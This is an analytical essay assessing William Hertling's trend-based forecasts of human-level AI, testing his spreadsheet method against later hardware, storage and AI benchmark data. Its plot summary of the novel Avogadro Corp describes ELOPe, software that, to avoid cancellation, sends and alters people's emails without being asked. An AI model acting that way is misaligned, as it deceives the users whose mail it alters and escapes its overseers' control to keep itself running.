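# William Hertling's forecasts of human-level AI and the Singularity

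## Who William Hertling is and what he tried to forecast

William Hertling is an American programmer and science fiction writer. Since about 2012 he has argued that anyone can estimate when human-level AI will arrive by extending trends in computer hardware. Human-level AI, which he also calls strong AI, is a general-purpose machine that can match a person's intelligence. He predicted it would arrive between 2024 and 2050, and he expected hobbyists to help build it. He made the case in blog posts, a magazine article and talks, mostly while working a day job and writing novels on the same theme.

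Hertling came to AI forecasting from computer networking. In the 1990s he was a graduate student in computer science at the University of Arizona, where he recalls working under Larry Peterson on a framework for writing network protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. A big problem for the students was how to send video over a network. People kept saying it would work next year, and after several years he gave up guessing about software and started tracking hardware instead. By 2012 he was working on web and social media for the computer maker HP. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Science Fiction and Technothriller Writer*, a speaker's biography from 2019, describes him as a writer, web strategist and programmer. Nothing in it suggests a career in AI research, which matters when he disagrees with roboticists. He has tinkered with hardware, though, and once wired seven phone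 lines into the back of an Apple //e to run an online chat system.

He drafted his first novel, *Avogadro Corp*, in December 2009 and published it two years later. In the story, a programmer at Avogadro, a thinly disguised Google, builds ELOPe, software that rewrites people's emails to make them more persuasive, and hides an instruction in it to save the project from cancellation. ELOPe starts sending and altering emails without being asked, and the company has accidentally created the first AI. Hertling followed the novel with three sequels, *A.I. Apocalypse*, *The Last Firewall* and *The Turing Exception*. He later compared real products, including Google's suggested email replies, with the first novel's plot.

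### The nonfiction record

The forecasts themselves lie scattered over more than a decade of short pieces. In date order:

- March 2012: a panel on AI at South by Southwest, the technology and arts festival in Austin, with the novelist Daniel Wilson and Chris Robson, the founder of a data analysis firm. What remains is a journalist's report, the Los Angeles Times' *Be afraid* (2012), and Hertling's own retellings. The reporter, Jon Healey, advised a grain of salt, since two of the three speakers wrote novels about wars between people and machines.
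- April 2012: an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, *The Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Is Open* (2012), in which Hertling answers a roboticist from that panel and makes the case for hobbyists.
- June 2012: "How To Predict The Future", a guest post for the blog of the venture capitalist Brad Feld. This is the fullest account of the method, and it came with a spreadsheet on human-level AI for readers to explore.
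- March 2014: a 45-minute interview with Nikola Danaylov, who runs the podcast Singularity Weblog. Danaylov (2014), in *William Hertling*, gives a summary of the topics; the conversation itself, from the previous November, exists as audio and video.
- Autumn 2014: a blog post, "Elon Musk and the risks of AI", in which Hertling sides with Musk's view that AI could be dangerous. A nine-question poll of the public followed in November, *The AI Risks and Benefits Survey* (2014). The post invites answers and carries no results.
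- March 2015: a second interview, 70 minutes long, again as a recording with a summary, in Danaylov (2015), in *William Hertling*.
- 2015: several blog posts. One covers the technology in *The Last Firewall*, chiefly computers implanted in the brain. Two deal with automation: a quarrel with National Public Radio's estimates of which jobs machines would take, and a note on a self-driving truck. There was also a talk in the Netherlands, of which his blog preserves a reading list for the audience.
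- January 2016: a reply to Mark Zuckerberg, who had written that more computing power would not by itself produce general AI. Hertling (2016) agreed that it would not, and explained why he thought it still governed the timing.
- 2018: a round-up of news that resembled his plots. By then, Hertling wrote, there were too many such items to blog about each one. He labelled Google's Smart Compose, which completes sentences in emails, as Google's version of ELOPe.
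- After 2018: a long break, and then an undated announcement that he was returning to writing and blogging. Hertling mentions ChatGPT in a post from about the same time, so the return can hardly be earlier than the end of 2022.

Slides from a talk at Defrag, a technology conference, also survive, without the speech that went with them.

"How To Predict The Future" dates from June 22, 2012, according to the listing on Feld's site that begins with Feld's *What's Happening Today That No One Sees?* (2016). The essay was posted again in April 2013, so readers who find that copy may assume it was written that year. The ten-month difference matters little for a forecast that runs to 2050, but it does matter for the essay's short-range claims and its check against the internet connection Hertling had when he wrote it.

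Most of what follows draws on that essay, because it is the only piece that gives his numbers and formulas in enough detail for someone else to redo the calculations. The other items add arguments and a few claims with dates.

### What the words mean

Hertling's readers sometimes had trouble telling whether he was asking about AI or AGI (artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI). One of them, who signed himself Calum, wrote after filling in the 2014 survey that he had answered the first two questions for AI and most of the others for AGI. Hertling's essay forecasts when a general-purpose computer will be able to "simulate human level intelligence", not when software will beat people at a single task, which some software already did in 2012. His description covers only the machine's ability and leaves open whether it is conscious or has aims of its own. Unfortunately,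 the essay also offers no test for whether a computer has reached human level.

The Singularity is a hoped-for or feared point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow or predict events. According to Healey's report of the Austin panel, this would happen through machines improving their own instructions without human help, with each upgrade making the next one easier. Human-level AI would come earlier, because a machine about as capable as its designers could take over some of the design work. A forecaster who had a date for human-level AI would still need to estimate how long the rest would take.

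Both forecasts usually lean on an exponential trend, which is growth by a constant factor each year. If a computer runs 100 million instructions per second and its successors double in speed every two years, the speed reaches 3,200 million after ten years and 102,400 million after twenty. The second decade adds 32 times as much speed as the first, although the rate of growth never changes. On an ordinary chart, the curve looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the side stands for multiplication by the same number, it is a straight line, which is easy to extend into the future. Hertling often calls such growth a "linear trend" for this reason, which can mislead newcomers because linear growth normally means adding the same amount every year.

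### Kurzweil's argument and Hertling's version of it

The best-known advocate of this way of forecasting AI is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the term "Singularity." Danaylov's first interview with Hertling covers how that book and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* affected him.

Kurzweil's case rests on one chart, which shows how much computation a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. He explained it in a June 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*. The line starts in 1939 at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar and ends at 135 billion. It stayed straight on a logarithmic scale as engineers moved from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. Kurzweil called the total gain 75 quadrillionfold, but the two numbers he gave imply about 19 quadrillion. The error hardly matters,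 because a factor of four is two doublings out of more than fifty. Either figure works out to one doubling roughly every year and a half over the 81 years he counts.

To get from the trend line to a date, Hertling needed to know how much computation a human mind requires. In the interview he put it at about a trillion calculations per second, which he expected in 2029, but he did not say what the machine would cost. At 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, hardware that fast already cost less than eight dollars. If he meant a trillion per dollar, about three more doublings were needed, and at a year and a half each they would end around 2028, close to his date. Such a forecast depends heavily on the estimate of what a mind requires, which cannot be read from a hardware chart.

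Ray Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999. By his account, experts who discussed it at Stanford soon afterwards mostly agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but thought it would take about a hundred years. Hertling wrote in 2012 that his fellow panelists and most of the audience at a science fiction event had similarly put strong AI fifty years off. He thought this a little dangerous, because people do not prepare for things that distant.

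Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is 2045. He kept both dates in the 2024 interview, though he allowed that the first milestone would probably come sooner. He kept them again at a Barcelona event in March 2025, where he called 2045 a conservative estimate, according to the LifeArchitect.ai transcript *Ray Kurzweil*. He uses "Singularity" somewhat differently from Healey, to mean the point at which people have merged with AI and expanded their own intelligence a millionfold. In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why that should take until 2045 if machines reach human level by 2029. Kurzweil replied that the merger needs technology for connecting brains to computers, which he expects in the 2030s, and that progress will be exponential without any sudden jump. He also said that the machine of 2029 should compare with the best person at each thing people do, rather than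 with one ordinary person.

Hertling adopted Kurzweil's straight line but changed what it measures. Kurzweil plots the most computation that a dollar bought at each date, whoever owned the machine, while Hertling used data from computers he had owned himself. He knew that supercomputers were far more powerful, but neither he nor the people he expected to attempt the invention had one. He thinks an invention becomes more or less inevitable once hundreds or thousands of people have hardware good enough to attempt it. He therefore wants to predict when a great many people will have enough computing power, and laboratory records are of limited use for that.

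The two men also treat software differently. In Barcelona, Kurzweil said that the overall gain is the gain in hardware multiplied by the gain in software, so better programs should bring the date forward. Hertling deliberately left software improvements out of his forecast because his years with streaming video had taught him not to trust predictions about them. Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls inside Hertling's range, but that range covers 26 years, so it is much more likely to include the right date than a single-year forecast is.

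Hertling never dated the Singularity in print. He came closest in Austin, where he told the audience that a cat has about a tenth of the brainpower of a person, so once a robotic cat can roam the streets, human-level AI should be roughly a decade away. Healey presented this as a milestone for the Singularity, but Hertling was talking about human-level AI and gave no calendar year. He was also partly joking, and added that he would be grabbing his kids and heading for the hills. If computer speeds double every two years, a tenfold gain takes between six and seven years, so his estimate of a decade is somewhat slow.

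Hertling set his novels ten years apart, from 2015 for *Avogadro Corp* to 2045 for *The Turing Exception*, and 2045 is also Kurzweil's year for the Singularity. Feld read the novels as predictions and wrote that nobody would know how accurate they were until 2045. Hertling extrapolated from real trends, but he was open about where he had departed from them. He said he put a brain implant into the epilogue of *Avogadro Corp* for theatrical reasons and did not think it feasible at the time. In his 2015 post on *The Last Firewall*, he was highly confident that implants would arrive in roughly the 2030s, and more confident of them than of strong AI. That ranking is hard to square with his first novel, in which an AI emerges in 2015, and is a good reason not to take the dates in the fiction as his forecasts.

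## How to forecast a technology from a hardware trend

Hertling's method needs only a spreadsheet and data on a few old computers. The forecaster works out how fast some property of computers has been growing, extends that growth forward, and finds the year when the property reaches the level an invention needs.

### The three steps

The growth rate comes from two machines of different ages. In Hertling's worked example, an Intel Pentium Pro from 1996 runs at 541 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and a Core i7 3960X from 2011 runs at 177,730. That is a gain of 328.5 times in 15 years. Because growth compounds, the yearly rate is the fifteenth root of the total:

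growth rate = (later value ÷ earlier value)^(1 ÷ years) = 328.5^(1/15) = 1.47

So processors became 47% faster each year and doubled in speed in a little under two years. The second step projects that rate forward:

forecast = latest value × growth rate^(years ahead)

For 2020, nine years after the base year, this gives 177,730 × 1.47^9, or 5.75 million MIPS. For 2025 it gives 39.7 million. (The spreadsheet keeps more decimal places, so anyone who types in 1.47 will get slightly lower figures.)

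The third step, which takes more judgment, is to estimate the hardware speed, bandwidth or size an invention needs before it can work, and then look up when the trend reaches that level. For streaming video, Hertling assumed a picture of 320 by 200 pixels, 16 frames a second and one byte per pixel. That comes to 1,024,000 bytes, or about 8.2 megabits, per second. He assumed that compression would cut this to a fifth, or about 1.6 megabits per second, which his trend for home internet connections reached in 2005.

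The method requires someone to think of the invention first. Hertling concedes that he could hardly have predicted Wikipedia, even with hindsight, but if he had had the idea, he could have used connection speeds to judge when enough people would be able to read and edit it. He also uses the method to check other people's claims. When a company called Lifenaut was archiving data about people so that software could imitate them after death, he compared this to streaming video in 1994, a wonderful idea that the hardware could not yet support.

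Hertling recommends testing whether a trend is real by using two past data points to forecast the present, then comparing the forecast with what you actually have. The first point should be the oldest good one, and the second should be about halfway to the present. The speeds of his 1986 and 1998 modems gave a forecast of 25 megabits per second for 2012, when he actually had 30. He doesn't give the modems' speeds, but 300 and 56,000 bits per second, both standard at one time or another, reproduce his forecast almost exactly. At that rate of growth, the forecast was about five months behind.

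Hertling cautioned that not everything grows exponentially and that some trends hit hard limits. The settlement of new land in the 1800s sped up for a long time, but it could not continue once the land ran out. Other trends provoke a reaction that stops them. Extending the growth of horse manure in 1890s New York would have led to a forecast that it would bury the city. People would have left before that happened, and in fact cars replaced horses. Hertling had used the method only for information technology and thought it suited only some technologies. His caveats are sensible, but a forecaster can't use them to identify in advance which trends are about to stop.

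### Streaming video and Napster

Hertling's two best-known successful forecasts are of online video and music. By his account, the spreadsheet gave 2005 for streaming video, and YouTube arrived in February of that year. It also gave 1999 or 2000 for a music downloading service, and Napster arrived in June 1999.

Both dates are impressive if Hertling wrote them down beforehand, but he reported them in 2012, long after the events. The essay reproduces no dated record from the 1990s, and he seems not to have published either forecast at the time. The only witness he mentions is his friend Gene Kim, a fellow graduate student, who laughed at the video prediction. The modem calculation can't serve as a record of that prediction, because it uses a modem from 1998 and he says he made the forecast about nine years before YouTube, or around 1996. He also kept columns for memory and disk size, and there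 is no way to know how many other forecasts he made from them and forgot.

A forecaster can do better by dating each forecast and marking the failures, so that readers can judge the record without relying on the forecaster's memory. DVD Demystified's *Jim's Predictions* lists one person's forecasts, most with the month in which he made them, and marks the failures. He expected the last CD-ROM drive to be made in 1999 and later commented that he had been far too optimistic. In June 1997 he predicted that consumers would have to wait until 2001 to record video on DVDs, which he scored as correct outside Japan.

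It is also unclear what counts as the arrival of streaming video. RealVideo came out in 1997 and played small, jerky clips over dial-up modems. At the other extreme, the DVD forecaster said in January 2005, a month before YouTube, that typical American consumers would need at least 16 more years to switch from discs to downloads and streaming. Someone who had forecast "streaming video" could have claimed success at several points in between. YouTube is a reasonable choice because it made online video ordinary, but Hertling chose it in hindsight.

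Hertling's bandwidth requirement was too high because he assumed fivefold video compression, while MPEG-1, a 1993 standard, already achieved about 26-fold. With MPEG-1's figure, his small picture needs only about 0.3 megabits per second, which the modem trend reaches around the start of 2002. He had some reason to be cautious, because decompressing video takes processing power, which was scarce in the mid-1990s. But this one assumption about software moved the date by almost four years, even though his method was designed to avoid forecasting software.

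Hertling gives no bandwidth requirement for Napster. A four-megabyte song takes nearly ten minutes to download at 56,000 bits per second, and a patient listener could have managed with a much slower modem. Music downloads have no sharp threshold like the one for live video, so this success is harder to credit to the method.

### Processor speeds after 2011

The MIPS table is a better test because Hertling published it before the years it covers. The measured figures here come mostly from Dhrystone, an old test program that runs a fixed mix of instructions. MIPS is a crude way to compare processors of different designs, but it is the measure Hertling chose.

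| Year | Hertling's projection (MIPS) | A fast processor of that year | Measured (MIPS) | Share of projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 566,000 | Intel Core i7 5960X, 8 cores | 298,000 | 53% |
| 2016 | 1.23 million | Intel Core i7 6950X, 10 cores | 320,000 | 26% |
| 2019 | 3.91 million | AMD Ryzen 9 3950X, 16 cores | 749,000 | 19% |
| 2020 | 5.75 million | AMD Threadripper 3990X, 64 cores | 2.36 million | 41% |

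Within three years, the projection was nearly double the measured speed. The Threadripper narrows the gap, but it was a workstation processor that cost about four times as much as the Core i7 3960X, so the Ryzen is a fairer comparison. From the 3960X to the Ryzen, speed grew by about 20% a year, while Hertling had projected 47%.

The 2025 figure is even further off. To get from the Threadripper of 2020 to 39.7 million MIPS, processors had to become almost 17 times as fast in five years. AMD's largest workstation processor of 2025 had 96 cores, 1.5 times as many, so each core would have needed to be about eleven times as fast as in 2020, and cores did not improve nearly that much. But much of the growth in computing moved to graphics processors, which his MIPS column leaves out.

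The sanity check would not have warned Hertling that growth was about to slow. A Pentium 4 from 2003 ran at 9,726 MIPS. Together with the Pentium Pro, it gives growth of 51% a year and a forecast of about 264,000 MIPS for 2011. The actual figure was 177,730, so the forecast was about one year ahead and the trend passes the check reasonably well. Growth slowed only afterwards, and a check against past data can't reveal a coming slowdown, though it can reveal that a trend was never steady.

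With only two points, the forecast also depends heavily on which processors are chosen. The 3960X was Intel's top desktop processor. The cheaper Core i5-2500K, from the same year, ran at 83,000 MIPS. Using that figure instead lowers the growth rate only from 1.47 to 1.40, but it cuts the forecast for 2025 from 39.7 million MIPS to 9.1 million. Hertling calls two data points "pretty reliable", which seems too generous to me for a forecast that runs for decades.

 

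### The last hard drive

Around 2006, Hertling plotted the capacity of magnetic hard drives, which store data on spinning disks, against that of flash drives, which store it in chips. On his plot, flash drives overtook hard drives in 2016, so he predicted that factories would make the last hard drive that year.

Ten years after that date, the industry is expanding. Evertiq's *Toshiba to double HDD capacity for AI data centres* (2026) describes a plan to invest about 60 billion yen ($380 million) in a Philippine plant that makes hard drives. Western Digital split off its flash business in February 2025. Its revenue in the next full fiscal year rose 36% to $12.9 billion, according to its *WD Reports Fiscal Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results* (2026).

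The trend itself held up well. In 2016 Samsung began shipping a flash drive of more than 15 terabytes, when the largest hard drives held about 10. But Hertling wrongly assumed that flash would eliminate hard drives once it offered more capacity. Buyers with huge amounts of data care more about the price per terabyte, and flash has never matched hard drives on that measure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *存储硬盘三巨头之一，宣布大举扩产* (2026) puts the cost of flash drives at about 20 times that of hard drives. It also cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that hard drives will hold about 60% of the world's data in 2030.

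His choice of data probably misled him too. He got his numbers from personal computers. Flash took over in most of those, while hard drives moved to data centers. About 90% of the hard-drive capacity Seagate makes now goes to enterprise customers, according to *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres* (Udinmwen, 2026).

At least one expert, the Microsoft computer scientist Jim Gray, foresaw this in slides from December 2006, which Newman (2022) reproduces. Gray knew that flash chips had doubled in capacity every year since 1995, but he also considered how long a disk takes to read. A large disk would need 5 to 15 hours to read from start to finish, and 15 to 150 days in random order. He concluded that flash would take over the disk's everyday work and that disks would be used for archives, as tape had been. Gray had much the same trend as Hertling, but he got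 a better answer by asking what each device was good for.

### A computer inside the skull

Hertling got the idea of brain implants from his chart of computer sizes. An Apple //e with two disk drives took up 1,782 cubic inches in 1986, and a Motorola Droid 3 phone took up 6.125 in 2012. The volume therefore shrank by a factor of 1.24 a year, or about a fifth. He assumed that a quarter-inch cube, about the size of a pencil eraser, would fit easily in a skull, and gave 2030 as the date.

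Hertling's arithmetic is wrong. A cube a quarter of an inch on each side has a volume of about 0.016 cubic inches. His table gives 0.12 cubic inches for 2030, which is nearly eight times too big and makes a cube about half an inch on each side. He may have compared 0.12 with 0.25 and forgotten to cube the second number. To reach his target, the Droid has to shrink 392-fold, which at his own rate takes a little over 27 years and puts the correct date at 2039.

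Hertling admitted that this trend had failed his sanity check. When he projected the Droid's size from the Apple //e and a small 1996 Toshiba laptop, he got about one cubic inch instead of the actual six. He called the prediction tricky and kept it as a rough guide, but the discrepancy makes a large difference to the forecast. If the faster shrinkage between the Apple and the Toshiba had continued, computers would have reached the quarter-inch cube in about 2026, 13 years before the date projected from the Apple and the Droid.

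The choice of device matters just as much after 2012. His table predicts a computer of 1.07 cubic inches in 2020. An Apple Watch from that year takes up about 1.1 cubic inches without its strap, which is very close to the forecast, but an iPhone 12, also from 2020, takes up 4.7, more than four times the forecast. Phones stopped shrinking because people wanted large screens and batteries, so a phone's volume is a poor guide to how small a computer engineers could make.

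Hertling's size requirement was also doubtful. In January 2024, surgeons placed the first Neuralink implant in a person's skull. The disc is about 0.2 cubic inches, more than ten times the volume of Hertling's cube, so an implant can be much larger than he assumed. But this one reads signals from the brain and passes them to a computer outside the body. A general-purpose computer in the skull would also need enough power and would have to avoid heating the tissue around it. The size chart doesn't address either problem. His 2030 date for an implanted computer could still prove right, but that would not make the calculation sound.

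### How other forecasters have fared

Dan Luu, a software engineer, tested how well this style of forecasting works by grading predictions that were old enough to check. His sample consisted of well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and did not include Hertling. He did not score statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could prove them wrong, and he found the work of John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler mostly too vague to grade.

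Patrick Dixon scored only 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's admirers had claimed 86% for the same list of predictions, so the score clearly depends heavily on the grader. Even so, a grader would have to excuse a lot of errors to call his record good.

Luu blames much of this on extending exponential trends without understanding what drives them. Dixon saw phone lines getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. Kurzweil expected computer performance to grow ever faster when chip engineers already expected the old gains to end. A small error in the growth rate also becomes a large error in the result, as when the Core i5 replaces the Core i7 in Hertling's spreadsheet.

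The people who did better in Luu's comparison mostly knew their subjects in depth. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, but largely by betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu chose these forecasters from memory and warns that this could bias the comparison, so their results are weaker evidence than the futurists' failures.

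Hertling opens his essay with his successes and relies on one idea for very different technologies, both habits that Luu criticizes. But he gives dates and formulas, so other people can find his mistakes, and he reports a sanity check that went badly. His best forecast was about network video, the subject he knew best. He had studied it as a graduate student and knew what a video signal required, whereas for hard drives and implants he had little more than the hardware trend to go on.

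## How he turned the trend into a date for human-level AI

Hertling dated human-level AI by extending his processor trend until it reached the power he thought a human mind needs. His 2012 essay gives a range of 2024 to 2050, and his Defrag slides give 2025 to 2050. The range is wide because nobody knows how complex human intelligence is, and the date depends on how many computers someone can put to work on the problem. He thought 2024 was the earliest likely year, assuming a cluster of at least 1,000 computers.

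Hertling shared the full spreadsheet behind these dates in 2012, but it no longer seems to be online, so readers can't check which estimates of the brain he used, where he got them or how many computers he assumed for 2050. His growth rate is still available, though, and is enough to work out roughly what the missing numbers were.

### Working back to the missing numbers

These results are calculated from Hertling's published figures, but he did not publish them. At 47% a year, computers become 1,000 times as fast in about 18 years (Hertling says 20), so a job that needs 1,000 computers in 2024 needs only one in about 2042. Over the 26 years of his range, speed grows about 23,000-fold. If he meant a single computer in 2050, the number of machines accounts for a factor of 1,000, which leaves a factor of only 23 for disagreement about the brain.

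His trend gives one computer 27 million MIPS in 2024, so 1,000 of them would have 27 billion. A single computer in 2050 would have 620 billion. Other people's estimates of the brain's computing power are much lower. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who used the same unit, judged in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) that a computer needs about 1,000 MIPS to process images as well as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. In a later report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith considered four ways of making the estimate and concluded that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough.

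The table shows when Hertling's trend reaches each estimate, to the nearest year. It treats one calculation as one instruction, which is crude.

| Estimate of what a mind requires | MIPS | One computer | 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2024 radio interview | 1 million | 2015 | 1998 |
| Moravec | 100 million | 2027 | 2010 |
| Open Philanthropy | 1 billion | 2033 | 2015 |
| Implied by Hertling's 2024 date | 27 billion | 2042 | 2024 |
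| Implied by Hertling's 2050 date | 620 billion | 2050 | 2032 |

By Moravec's estimate, 1,000 computers were already powerful enough two years before Hertling wrote. Hertling must have used much higher numbers, perhaps because he was thinking of simulating a brain in detail, which may take far more computing power than just doing what a brain does. His first podcast interview covered the falling cost of whole-brain simulation, according to Danaylov's summary.

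It is also hard to tell when hardware has reached the human level. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, gives a 30% chance that computers could already match the brain at a similar cost. It gives a 45% chance that they will first do so by 2040 and a 25% chance that they will do so later.

Desktop processors have since fallen behind Hertling's trend. If they keep improving by 20% a year, as they did from 2011 to 2019, 1,000 of them will reach 27 billion MIPS in about 2039, fifteen years behind his trend. Graphics processors have made up the shortfall. A single Nvidia H100, announced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, roughly Carlsmith's estimate for a whole brain.

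Hertling's forecast also covers only the computing power needed to run a mind, while modern AI systems need enormous amounts of computing for training as well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At 10^15 operations per second, one machine would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 1,000 machines would need about three. Hertling was right to include the number of computers, although he did not mention training as a reason.

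### The robotic cat

Hertling used a robotic cat as a simpler guide to the date. He expected one about ten years before human-level AI because he assumed a cat has 10% of a person's brainpower. But his own trend closes a tenfold gap in six years.

The ten-year figure comes from the Los Angeles Times, and Hertling may have given a shorter one. After Hertling (2012) posted a recording of the panel in *Podcast from The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a listener quoted the line as "about seven years", and he replied without correcting it. The 10% figure is also doubtful. A person's brain weighs about 1,350 grams, 45 times as much as a cat's at about 30 grams, and on his trend a 45-fold gap takes almost exactly ten years to close.

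None of this arithmetic matters much, because AI did not develop in order of brain size. In 2023 the language model GPT-4 passed the bar exam, while no robot could find its way around a neighborhood as a cat does, so anyone who expected cat-level AI to come first would have had no warning.

### Forty years of failed predictions

Hertling expected readers to object that people had been calling AI imminent for forty years. He answered that an invention is impossible until the hardware is good enough. This would explain the earlier failures, but forecasters had made much the same argument before. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records Moravec's 1978 prediction that brain-equivalent hardware would be cheap within ten years, and that thinking machines would arrive at about the same time if software kept pace. By 1998 he had moved his date for the hardware to the 2020s.

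Some forecasters on the list allowed extra time for software to follow hardware, which Hertling's method does not. In 1988 David Waltz expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought that AI might take another twenty years, until 2037, the midpoint of Hertling's range. In 2015 Richard Sutton gave an even chance that the software would follow within a decade of sufficient hardware.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in such dates. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar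 pattern. The data gave little support to a rival theory that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Hertling's forecast becomes 2037 under Armstrong's procedure, which is 25 years after 2012 and just inside the popular ten-year band. The forecast could still be right, and a third of predictions falling in that band is not a strong cluster. But Hertling could choose among estimates of the brain that gave dates decades apart, so he may have settled on ones that gave a comfortable date without noticing.

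The paper also criticizes forecasts like his more directly. People can predict the progress of steady work, such as shrinking transistors, fairly well, but they can't predict when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and asked how anyone would estimate when it would be solved. A forecaster who expects AI as soon as computers are fast enough must therefore show that it requires no new ideas. Hertling never tried to show this. He accepted that the problems were hard and trusted many talented people to solve them in time.

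### Limits on chips and the efficiency of brains

Hertling said he had heard before that chips would run into physical limits. In the mid-1980s he read that manufacturers could not shrink transistors much below those of the Intel 80386, but they went on shrinking them for decades. When clock speeds stalled, chipmakers added cores to work in parallel. He thought graphene or quantum processors might come next, and that speeds would keep rising at roughly the same rate whatever the technology.

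He was right that engineers would find ways around the limits, but wrong about the rate, at least for the desktop processors in his spreadsheet. Extra cores also help only when a program can divide its work among them, and a chart of MIPS doesn't show whether it can. Neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI, run so fast on graphics processors because their work is easy to divide.

Other critics told Hertling that programmers could produce intelligence more efficiently than nature had. He replied, "Sorry, but I'll bet on millions of years of evolution." His early date depends on this bet, because more efficient software could have made human-level AI possible before 2024.

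This assumption is uncertain. The brain had to be made of slow cells, fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, but evolution didn't select for minimizing the number of operations a computer would need to do the same work. A pocket calculator beats the brain at arithmetic with hardly any hardware, while a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary so much that nobody can yet say whether brains or computers are more efficient overall.

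### How much software changes the date

Hertling's method keeps the hardware requirement fixed, but better algorithms lower it over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) tracks the computing needed to train a program to recognize images as well as AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. By 2019, that training took 1/44 as much computing. On Hertling's trend, computers become only about 15 times as fast over the same seven years. The two gains multiply, because the more efficient program also runs on the faster computer.

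More recent work suggests even faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability. Researchers rarely run every AI model on the same tests, so the method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Chess ratings similarly compare players who have never met. After relating ability to the computing used in training, the researchers found that the training computation needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year, according to a summary of the same name by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the study.

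On Hertling's trend, hardware takes more than four and a half years to improve sixfold. If both trends ran together, the combined gain would be almost ninefold a year. The 23,000-fold gain that separates his earliest and latest dates would then take less than five years instead of 26. This is only an illustration, because efficiency gains in training don't carry over exactly to running a model, but his dates would clearly no longer hold after a change of that size.

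The sixfold figure is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. For 2023 to 2025 it estimates 16- to 60-fold a year, based on how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less computing. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that this result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose makers had used a great deal of computing to compensate for inefficient algorithms. But even threefold a year is well above Hertling's figure of 1.47 for hardware.

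Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, with the rest coming from more computing and data.

These shares understate the importance of hardware, because researchers need computers to discover better algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The best case for Hertling comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They note that training computation and the length of the tasks AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, investment in computing also leads to better algorithms, so a slowdown in computing slows AI as a whole. But they assume that software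 alone can't produce runaway progress, so we can't use their model to determine whether it could.

Even if computing does set the pace, Hertling tracked only part of its growth. Much of it came from companies buying more chips, and by 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI had linked 100,000 graphics processors in one cluster. On Hertling's trend, using 100,000 machines instead of 1,000 provides a given amount of computing power about 12 years sooner.

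The rate of progress has not been constant either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well different curves predict results that the researchers had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of ability. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and came largely from new training methods.

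AI may now also be speeding up its own development. AP (2026), citing an outside assessment, reported that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as it was a year ago. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators had unusual access, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how much of the speedup is due to AI.

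### The range in late 2026

The range of years Hertling predicted began almost three years ago. He never defined human-level AI, so whether it has arrived depends on the definition used. In late 2014 he described strong AI as "human level intelligence or better", which is no easier to test than the wording in his essay.

The Remote Labor Index is a demanding test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model. Two other leading models succeeded on about 21%.

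So the best AI still falls short of professionals on most of these projects. But nearly any single person would do worse than the AI, because the projects come from many trades, including architecture, animation and data analysis. If human-level AI means a machine that can reason and write roughly as well as an ordinary person on most subjects, it has arrived, and Hertling's early date was remarkably good. It has not arrived if it must match professionals in most work done on a computer, though another year of progress like the last could change that. Including physical work in the definition would push the date later. Hertling's wording fits any of these definitions, and under the stricter ones his forecast period has 24 years left.

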